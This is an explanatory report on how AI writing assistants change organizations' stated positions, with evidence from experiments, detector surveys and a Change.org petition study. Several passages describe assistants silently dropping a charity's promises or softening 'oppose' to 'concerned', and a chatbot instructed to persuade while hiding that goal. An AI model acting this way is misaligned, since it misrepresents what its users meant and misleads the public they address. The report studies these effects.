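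A second reviewer helps little without seeing the original draft. Suppose a press officer notices half of the promises that an assistant drops. If a manager independently compared the original draft with the AI version and also noticed half, together they would miss a quarter. But if the manager sees only the AI version, nothing on the page shows that a sentence about thirty beds is missing. The manager then catches almost none of the remaining omissions, and about half of the dropped promises are lost.

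### Warnings to writers

The experiment on warnings by Röttger and colleagues involved 669 UK adults, who wrote about political propositions in the same way as the participants in the main study. Most of them also saw a pop-up message, which they had to acknowledge before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between that paragraph and their own. The researchers chose at random which message each writer saw:

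- that AI tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, which writers generally welcomed
- that AI tends to make writers seem more extreme and less open to changing their views, which they generally disliked
- all four of these effects

Writers in a control group, who saw no message, edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own in 57.8% of cases. None of the messages significantly changed either figure. The experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Each group wrote only about 500 paragraphs, so a rise in the editing rate from 23% to 28% could be due to chance. The researchers also didn't ask readers to rate these paragraphs, so the experiment doesn't show whether warned writers made better edits.

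Röttger and colleagues conclude that writers probably don't accept the AI's distortions out of ignorance. That is true of ignorance about AI in general, but writers can't learn from a general warning how strangers would read the paragraph in front of them.

### Warnings to people who chat with AI

Warnings have worked much better in experiments where a chatbot tries to change people's minds. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. The chatbot argued for the policy and had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The researchers measured support on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

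Support rose by 12.6 points without any notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label, so the label made no meaningful difference. Support rose by only 6.3 points when the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including which side to argue, how to argue it and the order to hide its goal. People who saw the instructions also argued back more in their own minds and were more aware that someone was trying to persuade them.

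The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% or 99% knew this, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. The fuller notice gave people information they couldn't have worked out so easily. It's unclear which part of it mattered most, and its effect may fade once people have seen many such notices.

A much more general warning also helped. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with a model that usually argued against their own view, some participants read a few sentences explaining that AI models can sound convincing without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. Overall, warnings reduced opinion change by about 48%. Telling people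 which side the AI would take added no clear benefit, and people who saw a warning did not trust AI significantly less in general.

The 48% figure is uncertain because it depends on how Orchinik and Rand combined their results. When they pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the shift by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, or roughly a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift without a warning. The two estimates differ because opinions moved by very different amounts in the two experiments and across topics. Both still suggest that the warning helps.

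### Why warnings may work in a chat but not in a draft

The most likely reason is that people in a chat can easily tell whose argument they are reading. Both chatbot studies draw on the theory of persuasion knowledge, which holds that people resist persuasion when they recognize the attempt. In co-writing, accepted suggestions become part of the writer's own text, and the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed reworked them as their own. Writers may then no longer see the suggestions as someone else's attempt to persuade them, and so may not resist.

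Resisting the AI's influence also takes more work when writing than when chatting, because a writer who rejects a sentence has to replace it, while someone in a chat can ignore a weak argument and carry on. The writer also wants the assistant's help, whereas many people in the chatbot studies probably had no particular wish to hear from a campaign.

The warnings also differed. In the chatbot studies, people were warned that someone might have set the AI up to persuade them, while Röttger and colleagues warned of side effects of AI writing. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because telling people about the assistant's bias also failed in the co-writing experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues.

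Finally, the chatbot studies measured opinions, while Röttger and colleagues measured whether writers edited or preferred the AI text. A press officer who has been warned might therefore become more sceptical of the assistant's arguments and still send out its draft because it reads well. In that case, the warning would do more to protect the officer's beliefs than the charity's stated values.

An experiment could test these explanations by giving all participants the same warning, then showing half of them one-sided arguments in a chat and the other half the same arguments as inline suggestions. Measuring both the finished text and the writers' opinions would show whether the warning protected one but not the other.

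A warning that worked in such an experiment might not help much in an office, where usually nobody has told the assistant to persuade anyone. If an assistant changes "opposed" to "concerned" because that wording is more common, there is no hidden goal to disclose. Showing staff the standing instructions behind their writing software could still help. An officer who knew that the assistant had been instructed to keep a neutral tone would have a specific reason to check whether the draft still said the charity was opposed.

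### Changing the tool

Röttger and colleagues also tried to prevent the AI from exaggerating writers' opinions. They recruited 769 new writers, gave AI models the writers' reasons as bullet points, and had 2,543 readers rate the results. Without preventive measures, AI assistance made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale.

The researchers first gave the model a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance, explaining that AI writing makes people seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this. The distortion fell only to 6.2 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. A small benefit is still possible, but an organization couldn't rely on such an instruction to keep its positions intact.

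The researchers then tried reranking, in which the system produces several versions of a text and chooses one by a set rule. They used ratings from the main study to train two models. One predicted where readers would place an AI paragraph on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for). The other used the writer's bullet points to predict where readers would have placed the writer's own paragraph. The system generated ten AI paragraphs and chose the one whose predicted rating was closest to the rating predicted for the writer's own paragraph.

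To do this, it compared how far each paragraph and the writer's own text were from the midpoint of 50:

δ = |predicted stance of the AI paragraph − 50| − |predicted stance of the writer's own paragraph − 50|

A positive δ means that the AI paragraph seems more extreme than the writer, and a negative δ means that it seems more moderate. The penalty is the size of δ multiplied by 0.688 if the paragraph is too extreme, or by 0.448 if it isn't, because more writers in the main study objected to seeming too extreme. Suppose the writer's own paragraph has a predicted stance of 70, which is 20 points from the midpoint:

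| Predicted stance of AI paragraph | Compared with the writer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 15 points more extreme | 10.3 |
| 74 | 4 points more extreme | 2.8 |
| 65 | 5 points more moderate | 2.2 |

The system would choose the last paragraph, even though the one at 74 is slightly closer to the writer. That suits people who don't want to sound extreme, but a campaigning charity might prefer the opposite weights, because its members would presumably object more to a statement that is too weak. The formula also measures only strength, so a paragraph with a stance of 30 would get no penalty even though it takes the other side. The model is unlikely to produce such a paragraph when it has the writer's reasons, but an organization would want a separate check that the text takes the right side.

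Reranking reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 to 3.4 points, about 55%. But writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own only 48.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% without reranking. Reranking also weakened effects that writers liked. The boost to how confident and clear they seemed fell by about 27%, and the boost to how knowledgeable they seemed fell by about 17%.

These effects are hard to separate because readers tended to rate writers who seemed more extreme as more confident and clearer too. Reranking reduced a quality more when it was more closely correlated with seeming extreme. Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to build assistants that distort less if users like those assistants less.

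An employer, though, might accept duller drafts in return for accurate ones, because it chooses the software for its staff and has to answer for the statements they publish. It would still need a system that measures what it cares about. The reranking system was trained on thousands of rated paragraphs about British politics, and nobody has shown that it would detect a promise missing from a press release.

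### Writing the position down first

A simpler safeguard is to write down what a text must say before opening the assistant. For the Northgate statement, the note might read:

- We oppose the closure of the Northgate night shelter.
- We will keep thirty beds open.
- They will be open every night until the end of March.
- This does not depend on what the council decides.

A note like this will probably help, because it settles the main points before any suggestions arrive and gives the model more to work with. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, distortions were smaller when writers gave the models full paragraphs than when they gave them bullet points, so the officer should use complete sentences for anything that matters.

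Writing down a position beforehand doesn't prevent the shift. Participants in the studies by Röttger and colleagues had all set out their opinions before seeing the AI version, and most still accepted it unchanged. Those in the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues had recorded their opinions weeks earlier, and their opinions moved anyway. None of these studies compared people who had written down their views with people who hadn't, so doing so may still have reduced the shift somewhat.

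The note is probably more useful if someone checks the finished draft against it line by line. The AI version of the Northgate statement would fail on all four lines, and the check would take less than a minute. A manager who had never seen the officer's original draft could also do it.

The closest evidence comes from Kaliutau's experiment, in which a checklist helped AI models catch changes of meaning. But the checklist covered general features of a text, not an organization's own commitments, and no people used it. People who use the same checklist every day may start ticking the boxes without reading. A trial in a few press offices could compare ordinary review with checklist review by planting changes in some drafts and counting how many each group catches.

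A reviewer who checks a draft only against a list of existing commitments will miss new ones. In the Northgate example, the AI version added that the charity "remain[s] committed to working with partners", which isn't in any of the four lines. The reviewer should also mark every promise in the draft and ask who agreed to it. If the director decides to change a commitment, the list should change first, so there is a record of the decision.

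Some organizations have written rules for using AI in their communications. Global Canopy, an environmental non-profit, has published guidance for everyone who creates its content, including contractors. Its stated concerns include misinformation, work quality and public trust. Covering contractors is sensible, because an outside writer is less likely to know which sentences in a statement are promises. But a rule about when staff may use AI doesn't ensure that they compare the draft with the organization's position, so it would also need to include instructions for checking.

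### Rules on neutrality and labelling

AI developers publish their own rules on political neutrality. Under the Model Spec (2025), OpenAI's models should take an objective point of view by default and not pursue their own agenda. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) favours balanced information and neutral terms on contested questions. Both allow the models to write one-sided text when a user asks for it.

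These rules address the risk that an assistant will push its users toward one political side, but not the risk that it will weaken a position they already hold. They could increase the second risk if the model applied them to the user's own text. "Proposed changes to night shelter provision" is a more neutral phrase than "the council's plan to close the Northgate night shelter", but the charity doesn't want to be neutral about the plan. Tests that compare a model's answers to matching left-wing and right-wing requests could also miss the problem, because a model that softened both sides equally would pass.

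In the European Union, the main rule concerns disclosure. Article 50 of the AI Act, which the European Commission says has applied since 2 August 2026, requires organizations to disclose when AI has generated or altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, they don't have to disclose this if the text has been through human review or editorial control and a person or organization takes responsibility for it.

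The European Commission (2026) issued its final guidelines on 20 July. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, an earlier draft defined public interest broadly to include public administration, health, the environment and consumer protection. It interpreted the exemption for human review narrowly. Another firm, Peterka & Partners, notes that the duty depends on the date of publication, so it can also cover a text drafted before August and published later. The trade publication PPC Land puts the maximum fine at 3% of turnover. Once the Commission and the EU's AI Board have approved the voluntary code of practice, organizations can sign it to help show that they comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*.

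The exemption will probably cover most co-written text from organizations that review what they publish. If the housing charity were in the EU and its director had properly reviewed the softened Northgate statement and taken responsibility for it, the statement wouldn't need a label. *AI made it?*, a guide to the rules from the advisory firm Ecovis, says that sustainability reports on a company's website need a visible label if AI has been used on them, unless the company can document both genuine review and editorial responsibility. The guide also says that standard editing and minor alterations don't need marking, and an organization might well count changing "opposed" to "concerned" as either.

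Even where a label is required, readers learn from it only that AI was involved, not what the organization meant to say or which promise the AI removed. The chatbot experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggests that such labels do little to make people more critical, and they cite research that found the same for written persuasive messages. They stress that their own results concern the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI, not the labelling of published text.

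The exemption could do more than the label to prevent drift, because it gives organizations a legal reason to record who reviewed a text and who is responsible for it. It's too early to know whether this has made reviews more careful. A signature alone would prove little, since the director could sign the softened statement after a quick read. If the charity also kept the officer's original draft with the signed version, anyone could later see that the promise about the thirty beds had disappeared and ask the director whether that was intended.

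## How much of organizations' published text is written with AI

By late 2024, AI was writing or substantially revising up to a quarter of the text in corporate press releases. Most estimates for public bodies are lower, often under 10%, but they are rising too. Few organizations disclose their use of AI, so researchers have to infer it from the wording, and their estimates depend heavily on the method they use.

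### Two ways to measure it

One way to measure this is to run every document through an AI-text detector and calculate the share it flags, such as 9% of newspaper articles. Many of the studies below use detectors from a single company, Pangram.

The other way is to estimate a share for a whole collection without classifying any single document. Researchers treat the collection as a mixture of human and AI text:

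word frequencies in the collection = (1 − a) × human frequencies + a × AI frequencies

Researchers take the word frequencies for human writing from texts that predate ChatGPT, and those for AI writing from texts they had a model write. Then they find the value of a, the AI share, that best fits the collection.

Suppose the word "crucial" appears in 1% of human sentences and 6% of AI sentences, and in 2% of the sentences in this year's press releases. (These figures are invented.) Then

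2 = (1 − a) × 1 + a × 6, so a = (2 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 20%

This answer depends heavily on the assumed rates at which people and AI use the word. If people have picked up the word from AI and use it in 1.5% of the sentences they write themselves, the true share is 0.5 / 4.5, or 11%. If newer models use it in 3.5% of sentences, the share is 1 / 2.5, or 40%.

Using many words at once makes the estimate steadier. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) got the best results with adjectives. In peer reviews for the 2024 ICLR conference, for example, a sentence was 34.7 times as likely as before to contain "meticulous". Liang also tested the method on mixtures of human and AI press releases with a known AI share, and its estimates were off by less than 3.3 percentage points.

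The method estimates the share of text that AI wrote, not the share of documents, so a result of 20% could mean that AI wrote one release in five or a fifth of every release.

### How errors distort a low estimate

Detectors sometimes flag human text (a false positive) and sometimes miss AI text. The share of documents they flag is therefore

flagged share = a × (share of AI texts caught) + (1 − a) × (false-positive rate)

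Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The table shows what it would report for 1,000 press releases.

| Releases actually written by AI | Releases flagged | Share of flagged releases that are human |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 28 | 35% |
| 100 | 99 | 9% |
| 300 | 277 | 3% |

When AI wrote only 20 of the releases, the detector's count is 40% too high, and more than a third of the releases it flags are false positives. False positives hardly matter when AI wrote 300, and the count is slightly too low.

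Researchers can correct for this if they know both error rates, but these vary with the kind of text. Liang found that seven detectors in common use in 2023 misclassified more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. An international charity whose staff write in a second language could therefore have appeared to use AI heavily when it used none.

Detectors' error rates also change as new AI models appear. *IdeaLens* (2026) describes a test of detectors on stories by four recent models. EditLens, an openly available detector, caught almost none of the stories when it used one threshold for every kind of writing. With a separate threshold for each kind, it caught 82% of the stories by GPT-5.6 Sol but 7% of those by Claude Fable 5.1. Pangram's commercial detector caught at least 99% of each model's stories. A researcher who kept using an old detector could therefore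 measure a decline in AI use while it was growing.

### What detectors count as AI writing

Both methods mostly miss light editing. Liang found that using ChatGPT only to proofread changes too few words to explain the rise in AI text in peer reviews. In workplace logs, requests to refine text outnumber requests to generate it, so these estimates probably miss a good deal of AI use at work.

Some of the AI use that detectors miss could matter a lot. If the Northgate press officer had typed the whole statement but accepted one suggestion that changed "oppose" to "are concerned about", no detector would flag it. But a good detector would flag a statement that the assistant had drafted from full notes, even if it kept the charity's position. The figures below therefore show how often AI could have changed what organizations say, not how often it did.

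### Press releases and job postings

The broadest study of organizations' writing is *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, in which Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the mixture method to texts from January 2022 to September 2024. They estimated these AI shares for late 2024:

| Type of text | Estimated AI share of the text |
|---|---|
| Corporate press releases | up to 24% |
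| Press releases by United Nations country teams | almost 14% |
| Job postings by small firms | just under 10% |

The 24% is a share of text, although Scimex's news release about the study, *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI*, presents it as a share of releases. The share of releases containing some AI text could be much higher. Job postings are relevant here because many employers use them to describe their culture and values.

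In all of these types of text, AI use rose quickly after ChatGPT's release and then levelled off. The levelling off could mean that most organizations willing to use AI had already started. It could also mean that newer models wrote less like the ones the researchers had used to measure AI word frequencies, or that staff had learned to remove the obvious signs of AI writing.

### Newer estimates from the web

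A more recent study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), covers 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. It estimates that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) got a much lower figure, 10%, for English-language pages in July 2026. Both teams found the same ranking among types of web address.

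| Type of address | Bestvater and colleagues, 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The gap is surprising because both teams used the same open version of Pangram's detector. The results differ partly because Visokay and colleagues corrected for AI text that the detector missed, while Bestvater and colleagues reported the share it flagged. Visokay and colleagues also left out very short pages. But missed text may not explain the whole gap, because Pew Research Center, where Bestvater works, found similar overall shares when it ran 62,370 of the pages through Pangram's commercial detector. Either both detectors miss much of the same text, or the correction by Visokay and colleagues is too large.

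The low figure for government pages, 0.8%, is particularly uncertain. Bestvater and colleagues had only 669 .gov pages from 2026, so it represents about five pages. Their detector also flagged 0.2% to 0.4% of .gov pages from before ChatGPT existed.

All these shares include pages that haven't been updated for years. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Organizations' new pages are therefore likely to contain a higher share of AI text than their websites as a whole.

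### Newspapers

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran about 250,000 newspaper articles through Pangram's detector. Some of the researchers work for Pangram. In the main sample of 186,507 articles, which 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025, the detector classed 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-generated.

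False positives can account for only a small share of the 17,059 articles the detector flagged out of 186,507. Among 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, it flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged fewer than 200 of the 186,507.

AI use was more common at smaller newspapers. The detector flagged 9.3% of articles in newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% in larger ones. The rate was especially high for weather reports, which seldom express a newspaper's values. It also varied by owner, from under 1% at Hearst to over 15% at Boone Newsmedia. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, only seven included a disclosure of AI use.

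Opinion pages come closer to stated positions. Russell and colleagues examined 44,803 opinion articles from three leading papers, and the flagged share rose as follows:

| Newspaper | 2022 | 2025 (to mid-September) |
|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| *The Wall Street Journal* | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| *The Washington Post* | 0.2% | 4.3% |

The 2022 figures are about what false positives alone would produce, so AI use was effectively zero that year. In summer 2025, the detector flagged 4.6% of the three newspapers' opinion articles and 0.7% of their news articles. Most of the flagged opinion articles mixed human and AI text.

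Guest contributors, especially politicians, executives and scientists, used AI far more than regular columnists, whose rate was under 0.5%. The rise on these pages is therefore stronger evidence about the companies, universities and political offices that guests represent than about the newspapers' own editorial positions.

Organizations' AI text also reaches newspapers through quotations. Russell and colleagues describe an article in the *Calexico Chronicle* that the detector classed as human-written, except for a quotation about a grant for trees and shade at local schools. In the quotation, the grant is "an important step forward in our efforts to create healthier, more sustainable learning environments". The reporter probably received the quotation already written.

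The newspaper share may have grown since 2025. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a newer Pangram detector labelled 188 of 1,000 US news and opinion articles from 10 and 11 November 2026 as AI. But the researchers used this sample to compare detectors, so the share for newspapers in general may differ.

### Congressional press releases

Members of the US Congress state their positions in press releases, and their staff use AI to write some of these releases, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In *the em—dash em—beds in Congress*, Czuma (2026) looked for traces of this by counting em dashes, the long dashes that many readers associate with AI, in 146,239 releases from 2021 to 2025.

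Czuma counted only dashes with no space on either side. These used to be rare in press releases, because standard keyboards have no key for them and Associated Press style puts spaces around a dash. The share of releases containing one was about 13% from 2021 to 2023, 14.7% in 2024, and 24.8% in 2025.

A dash can't show that AI wrote a particular release, since some people have always liked them and anyone can delete them. For the whole collection, the mixture formula gives a rough idea of what the increase could mean. If AI caused all of it, and every AI-written release contained such a dash, AI wrote about 14% of the 2025 releases:

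(24.8 − 13) / (100 − 13) = 14%

If only half of AI-written releases contained one, the figure would be 11.8 / 37, or 32%.

AI may not have caused all of it, because a new Congress began in January 2025 and brought new staff. Three findings suggest that this isn't the main explanation:

- Dashes almost doubled in the 224 offices that were present in every year.
- They rose by similar amounts among continuing Democratic and Republican offices.
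- In the web pages that Bestvater and colleagues studied, em dashes also started to rise steeply in early 2025, and a new Congress could hardly have caused that.

New staff and AI may also be parts of the same explanation, since Decker found in *Who Uses AI in Congress?* that AI use spreads largely as staff move between offices. Decker ran the Congressional Record, the official record of proceedings, through Pangram's AI detector, which flagged 25% of the documents that members submitted in the latest three months.

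The date when dashes became more common probably doesn't show when offices started using AI. Words that AI uses often, such as "underscore", began to appear more in the releases in 2023 and 2024, before dashes did. Offices may have adopted AI gradually, then moved to models that used more dashes. If developers now train models to use fewer dashes, the count could fall even if staff use AI more.

Czuma treats the result as exploratory because one of the study's planned checks failed. Software was supposed to remove the dash that follows the place name at the start of a release, but a dash remained near the start of about 5% of releases, more than the 2% the plan allowed. The remaining dashes probably made little difference, because most have spaces around them and the study didn't count dashes with spaces around them.

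### Parliaments and government bodies

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, built their own detector for the written statements ministers use to announce government policy to the UK Parliament and for motions by members of the Swedish parliament. They trained it on older parliamentary texts and on AI versions written from summaries of those texts, so it should be better at recognizing full AI drafts than human texts that AI has polished.

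They classified each text as a whole and then paragraph by paragraph, flagging any text with at least one AI paragraph.

| Texts | Flagged as a whole | With at least one flagged paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| UK, January to April 2026 | 2.1% | 15.5% |
| Sweden, 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Sweden, September 2025 to April 2026 | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The earlier figures are false positives, because those texts predate ChatGPT. A large increase remains after subtracting them. But the UK paragraph figure had already risen to 3.5% in 2022, when ChatGPT was available only in the final month. Ministers' language was presumably changing for other reasons, which may also explain some of the later rise. The whole-text figure for the UK in 2026 probably represents about half a dozen statements, since ministers make roughly 800 a year.

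Suvanto and colleagues also searched the texts for any mention of AI assistance. They found none, although guidelines from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an international association of parliaments, recommend labelling AI-assisted documents.

AI use varies widely between government bodies too. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) used Pangram's detector to check about 3,000 documents from ten US and Chinese government sources. Pangram partly funded the study. The detector flagged almost no text in documents from 2021. By early 2026, it flagged an average of 5% of the text in the US documents and 7% in the Chinese ones, but the increase was statistically significant for only four of the ten sources.

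The detector flagged the largest share of text, 13%, in documents from the regulator that writes many of China's rules on generative AI. In the US, it flagged 10% of the text in an Army journal and none in releases from the White House science office, though the sample included only five documents from that office for 2026. The Army journal publishes essays about doctrine, while the Chinese regulator's documents can set out what the state requires, so the same share of AI text could matter far more in the regulator's documents.

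## How the content of organizations' texts has changed, and how far AI is the cause

Company disclosures that contain AI writing tend to be more upbeat than others, and in one large study they were less specific to the company. Research on petitions and job posts comes closer to showing cause and effect, because it found that people's texts became more elaborate or more generic when they got access to an AI writing tool. But corporate prose was already growing more positive and less specific before ChatGPT, so AI can't account for the whole trend.

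### What companies tell investors

In an earnings call, a company's managers read prepared remarks on the latest results and then take questions from analysts. *More Than Human* used language models to detect AI-generated text in calls from 2015 to 2024, and found it more positive and more sophisticated than the rest. Managers with stronger incentives to mislead investors used less AI text, which makes it less likely that the positive tone is a deliberate attempt to gloss over bad results. A tendency of AI to write positively by default could raise the tone without anyone asking for it, as the drift view predicts. But managers with something to hide may use less AI text because they prefer to choose every word themselves.

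Irons (2025) found in *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure* that AI-like text became more common in managers' prepared remarks after the release of GPT-4 in early 2023, but not in their answers to questions. The same people give both on the same day, so a general change in how executives talk would probably have appeared in both. The AI-like passages were more positive, expressed less uncertainty and made more statements about the future. A company that sounds surer about next year may imply a stronger commitment than before, even if its plans haven't changed.

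Neither finding shows that AI caused the positive tone. Irons found more AI-like text among smaller and younger firms, which may be more upbeat anyway because they are trying to attract investors. *More Than Human* tested whether AI made the calls more informative, but not whether it made them more positive. The test used instrumental variables, a method that relies on an outside factor that influences whether a firm uses AI but can't affect the outcome in any other way. Calls with more AI text were associated with larger share price responses to earnings and more accurate analyst forecasts, and the test suggested that AI was the reason.

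Irons's results are less favourable to AI, because share prices followed the tone of ordinary text more closely than that of AI-like text. Both results could be right if AI helps managers explain their figures but investors pay less attention to the cheerful wording of AI-like text. That would fit the loose-talk view that readers discount official language.

US companies describe the main risks to their business in their annual reports. Giulia Redigolo and Niccolò Marcarini examined more than five million sentences from these risk sections, published between 2019 and 2024. According to Esade's *When AI writes risk*, sections with more AI text were shorter and easier to read, but also more standardized, more repetitive from year to year and less specific to the company. Investors traded less after the release of such sections, and share prices reacted more weakly and more slowly.

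The number of sentences classed as AI-generated rose by 38% after ChatGPT's release. If this is a relative increase, the method flagged 138 sentences after the release for every 100 it flagged before, when hardly any company could have used AI to write them. Up to 100 of those 138 (72%) could therefore be formulaic human writing that the method mistook for AI. Unless the researchers corrected for this, the finding that AI text is more standardized may be partly circular.

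Elizabeth Blankespoor also detected AI writing in all the major types of corporate disclosure. Esade's *GenAI and ESG* reports that these texts were more positive but less readable, which seems to contradict the study of risk sections. The results may differ because risk sections are unusually dense to begin with. If AI moves all texts towards the same moderately formal style, it will make a legal warning simpler and a plain announcement more complicated. The two studies may also have measured readability differently.

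*GenAI and ESG* suggests that companies may be using sophisticated prose to hide bad news. That is hard to reconcile with the finding in *More Than Human* that the managers with the most reason to hide something used AI least.

### Different criteria in peer reviews

AI may also change which subjects a text covers. The clearest professional example is peer reviews for the ICLR conference. Abdulhai and colleagues had an AI model list the strengths and weaknesses mentioned in about 18,000 reviews, one human and one AI for each paper. AI reviews were 136% more likely than human reviews to comment on whether others could reproduce the work and 84% more likely to comment on whether it would scale. Human reviews were 58% more likely to criticize a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to comment on its relevance.

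According to the paper's summary, AI reviews scored papers a point higher, but the averages in its results differ by only 0.3 points. If AI caused all of that difference and wrote 21% of the reviews, it raised the average score across the conference by about 0.06 points. The change in criteria could matter more, because researchers who keep reading comments about scalability will presumably write more about it in their next paper, whether or not they use AI.

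Pairing the reviews rules out the possibility that better papers attracted AI reviews, but it doesn't control for differences between the reviewers. Comparing the same reviewers' work before and after they started using AI would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

### What happened when Change.org added an AI tool

Change.org, a website where anyone can start a petition, provides much stronger evidence of cause. In 2023 it added a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that turns a short description of a cause into a full draft. People in the US, Great Britain and Canada got full access at the start of October 2023, eleven weeks before people in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used this delay to estimate the tool's effect. They collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024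 and applied a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of access = (change in the three countries with the tool) − (change in Australia)

The subtraction removes anything that affected petitions equally everywhere, such as a war in the news or the growing use of ChatGPT outside the site. It also avoids the main problem with the studies of company disclosures, because writers' access to the tool depended on where they lived. Before the tool arrived, petition trends in Australia were similar to those in the other countries.

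The main comparison was between 65 weeks before the tool and the 11 weeks when only the three countries had it. It left out the 26 weeks in between, when Change.org was testing the tool on some users.

| Feature of the petitions | Before the tool | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | 54 words longer |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 8 | 1.5 grades higher |
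| Variety of vocabulary (maximum 1) | 0.80 | 0.05 higher |
| Average similarity between petitions (maximum 1) | 0.24 | 0.056 higher |

These figures describe the effect of having access to AI, whether or not people used it. Corpus and colleagues estimate that AI wrote over half of the petitions by people who had access. The effect on the AI-written petitions was therefore probably larger than the table shows, perhaps nearly twice as large.

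After the tool arrived, the wording of petition titles changed in ways that could affect their message. The most common verbs had been short ones such as "stop" and "let", but "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent. Titles also became less specific. For example, "Establish sustainable shelter provision" doesn't make clear what the writer opposes, as "Stop the closure of the Northgate shelter" would (both titles are invented). The researchers described these changes over time without comparing countries, so this part of the evidence is weaker. They also didn't measure whether people started asking for different things.

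The new petitions were no more successful. During the period studied, only 39% of petitions reached ten signatures and 35% ever received a comment. Access to the tool lowered the share that got a comment within 30 days by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, but the margin of error ranges from a 6.4-point fall to a 1.3-point rise, so access may have made no difference or even helped slightly.

Poor writing can't easily explain this. Independent raters compared samples of petitions and judged those by writers with access to the tool to be better written (d = 0.96) and more persuasive (d = 0.86). An influx of careless writers is also unlikely, because about as many people used the site as before.

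Corpus and colleagues suggest three other explanations. The tool may have improved the prose without adding the local knowledge that makes a petition worth signing. Readers may have suspected AI and trusted the petition less. Or writers may have felt that the petition wasn't really theirs and shared it less with people they knew. The researchers couldn't test these explanations directly, but reader suspicion seems less likely than the other two, since the site did not tell readers during those eleven weeks that a petition might be AI-written.

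The study also followed 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition. Those who got access to the tool between their first and second petitions made the second about 39% longer, compared with about 6% for people who had access both times or neither time. This is good evidence that it changed how individual people wrote.

The evidence on outcomes is less clear. Among people who gained access between their first and second petitions, the odds of getting a comment were 25% lower for the second. But the odds fell by more, 34%, among people who had access for both. Second petitions seem to do worse in general, perhaps because people are more likely to return to the site after a success that they can't repeat.

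Relying mainly on one comparison country is also a weakness. For example, Australia's national referendum in October 2023 could have changed what Australians petitioned about. But Corpus and colleagues got consistent results when they built the comparison from New Zealand and India as well.

The Change.org results may not fully apply to organizations, mainly because everyone on the site used the same tool with the same hidden prompt. Texts from charities that use several models and write their own prompts would probably converge less than these petitions did. Most petitions also come from private individuals, who have no colleague to check the draft against an official position.

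### How text length can pass for similarity

The rise in similarity on Change.org may partly reflect how it was measured. Corpus and colleagues used embeddings, and some embedding systems give longer texts higher similarity scores regardless of topic.

An embedding works like an arrow whose direction represents the content of a text. In many systems, all the arrows lean partly in one shared direction. Suppose that every arrow has length 1 and extends a distance c in that direction, and that the rest of each arrow has nothing in common with the others. The average similarity between two texts is then

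c × c = c²

If longer texts lean further in the shared direction, their similarity score rises even though they share no more content. Raising c from 0.49 to 0.54 would raise the score from 0.24 to 0.29, nearly as much as the tool appeared to raise it on Change.org.

In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) showed that text length can affect similarity scores. They cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths, which kept the people and topics constant. With one embedding system, average similarity rose from 0.904 for the first ten words to 0.968 for the first 150. With another it rose from 0.452 to 0.612, but with a third it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

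This problem misled Liu in an earlier study, which seemed to show that conservatives' Reddit comments became more alike after ChatGPT's release, while liberals' changed much less. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. Their similarity score fell as they got shorter and levelled off when their length did, which made it look as if something had halted a trend towards variety.

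To test whether comment length could explain the difference between the two groups, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any year and either political side. The replacements reproduced 81% of the difference. The same test fully reproduced an apparent loss of variety on technical question-and-answer sites after ChatGPT's release.

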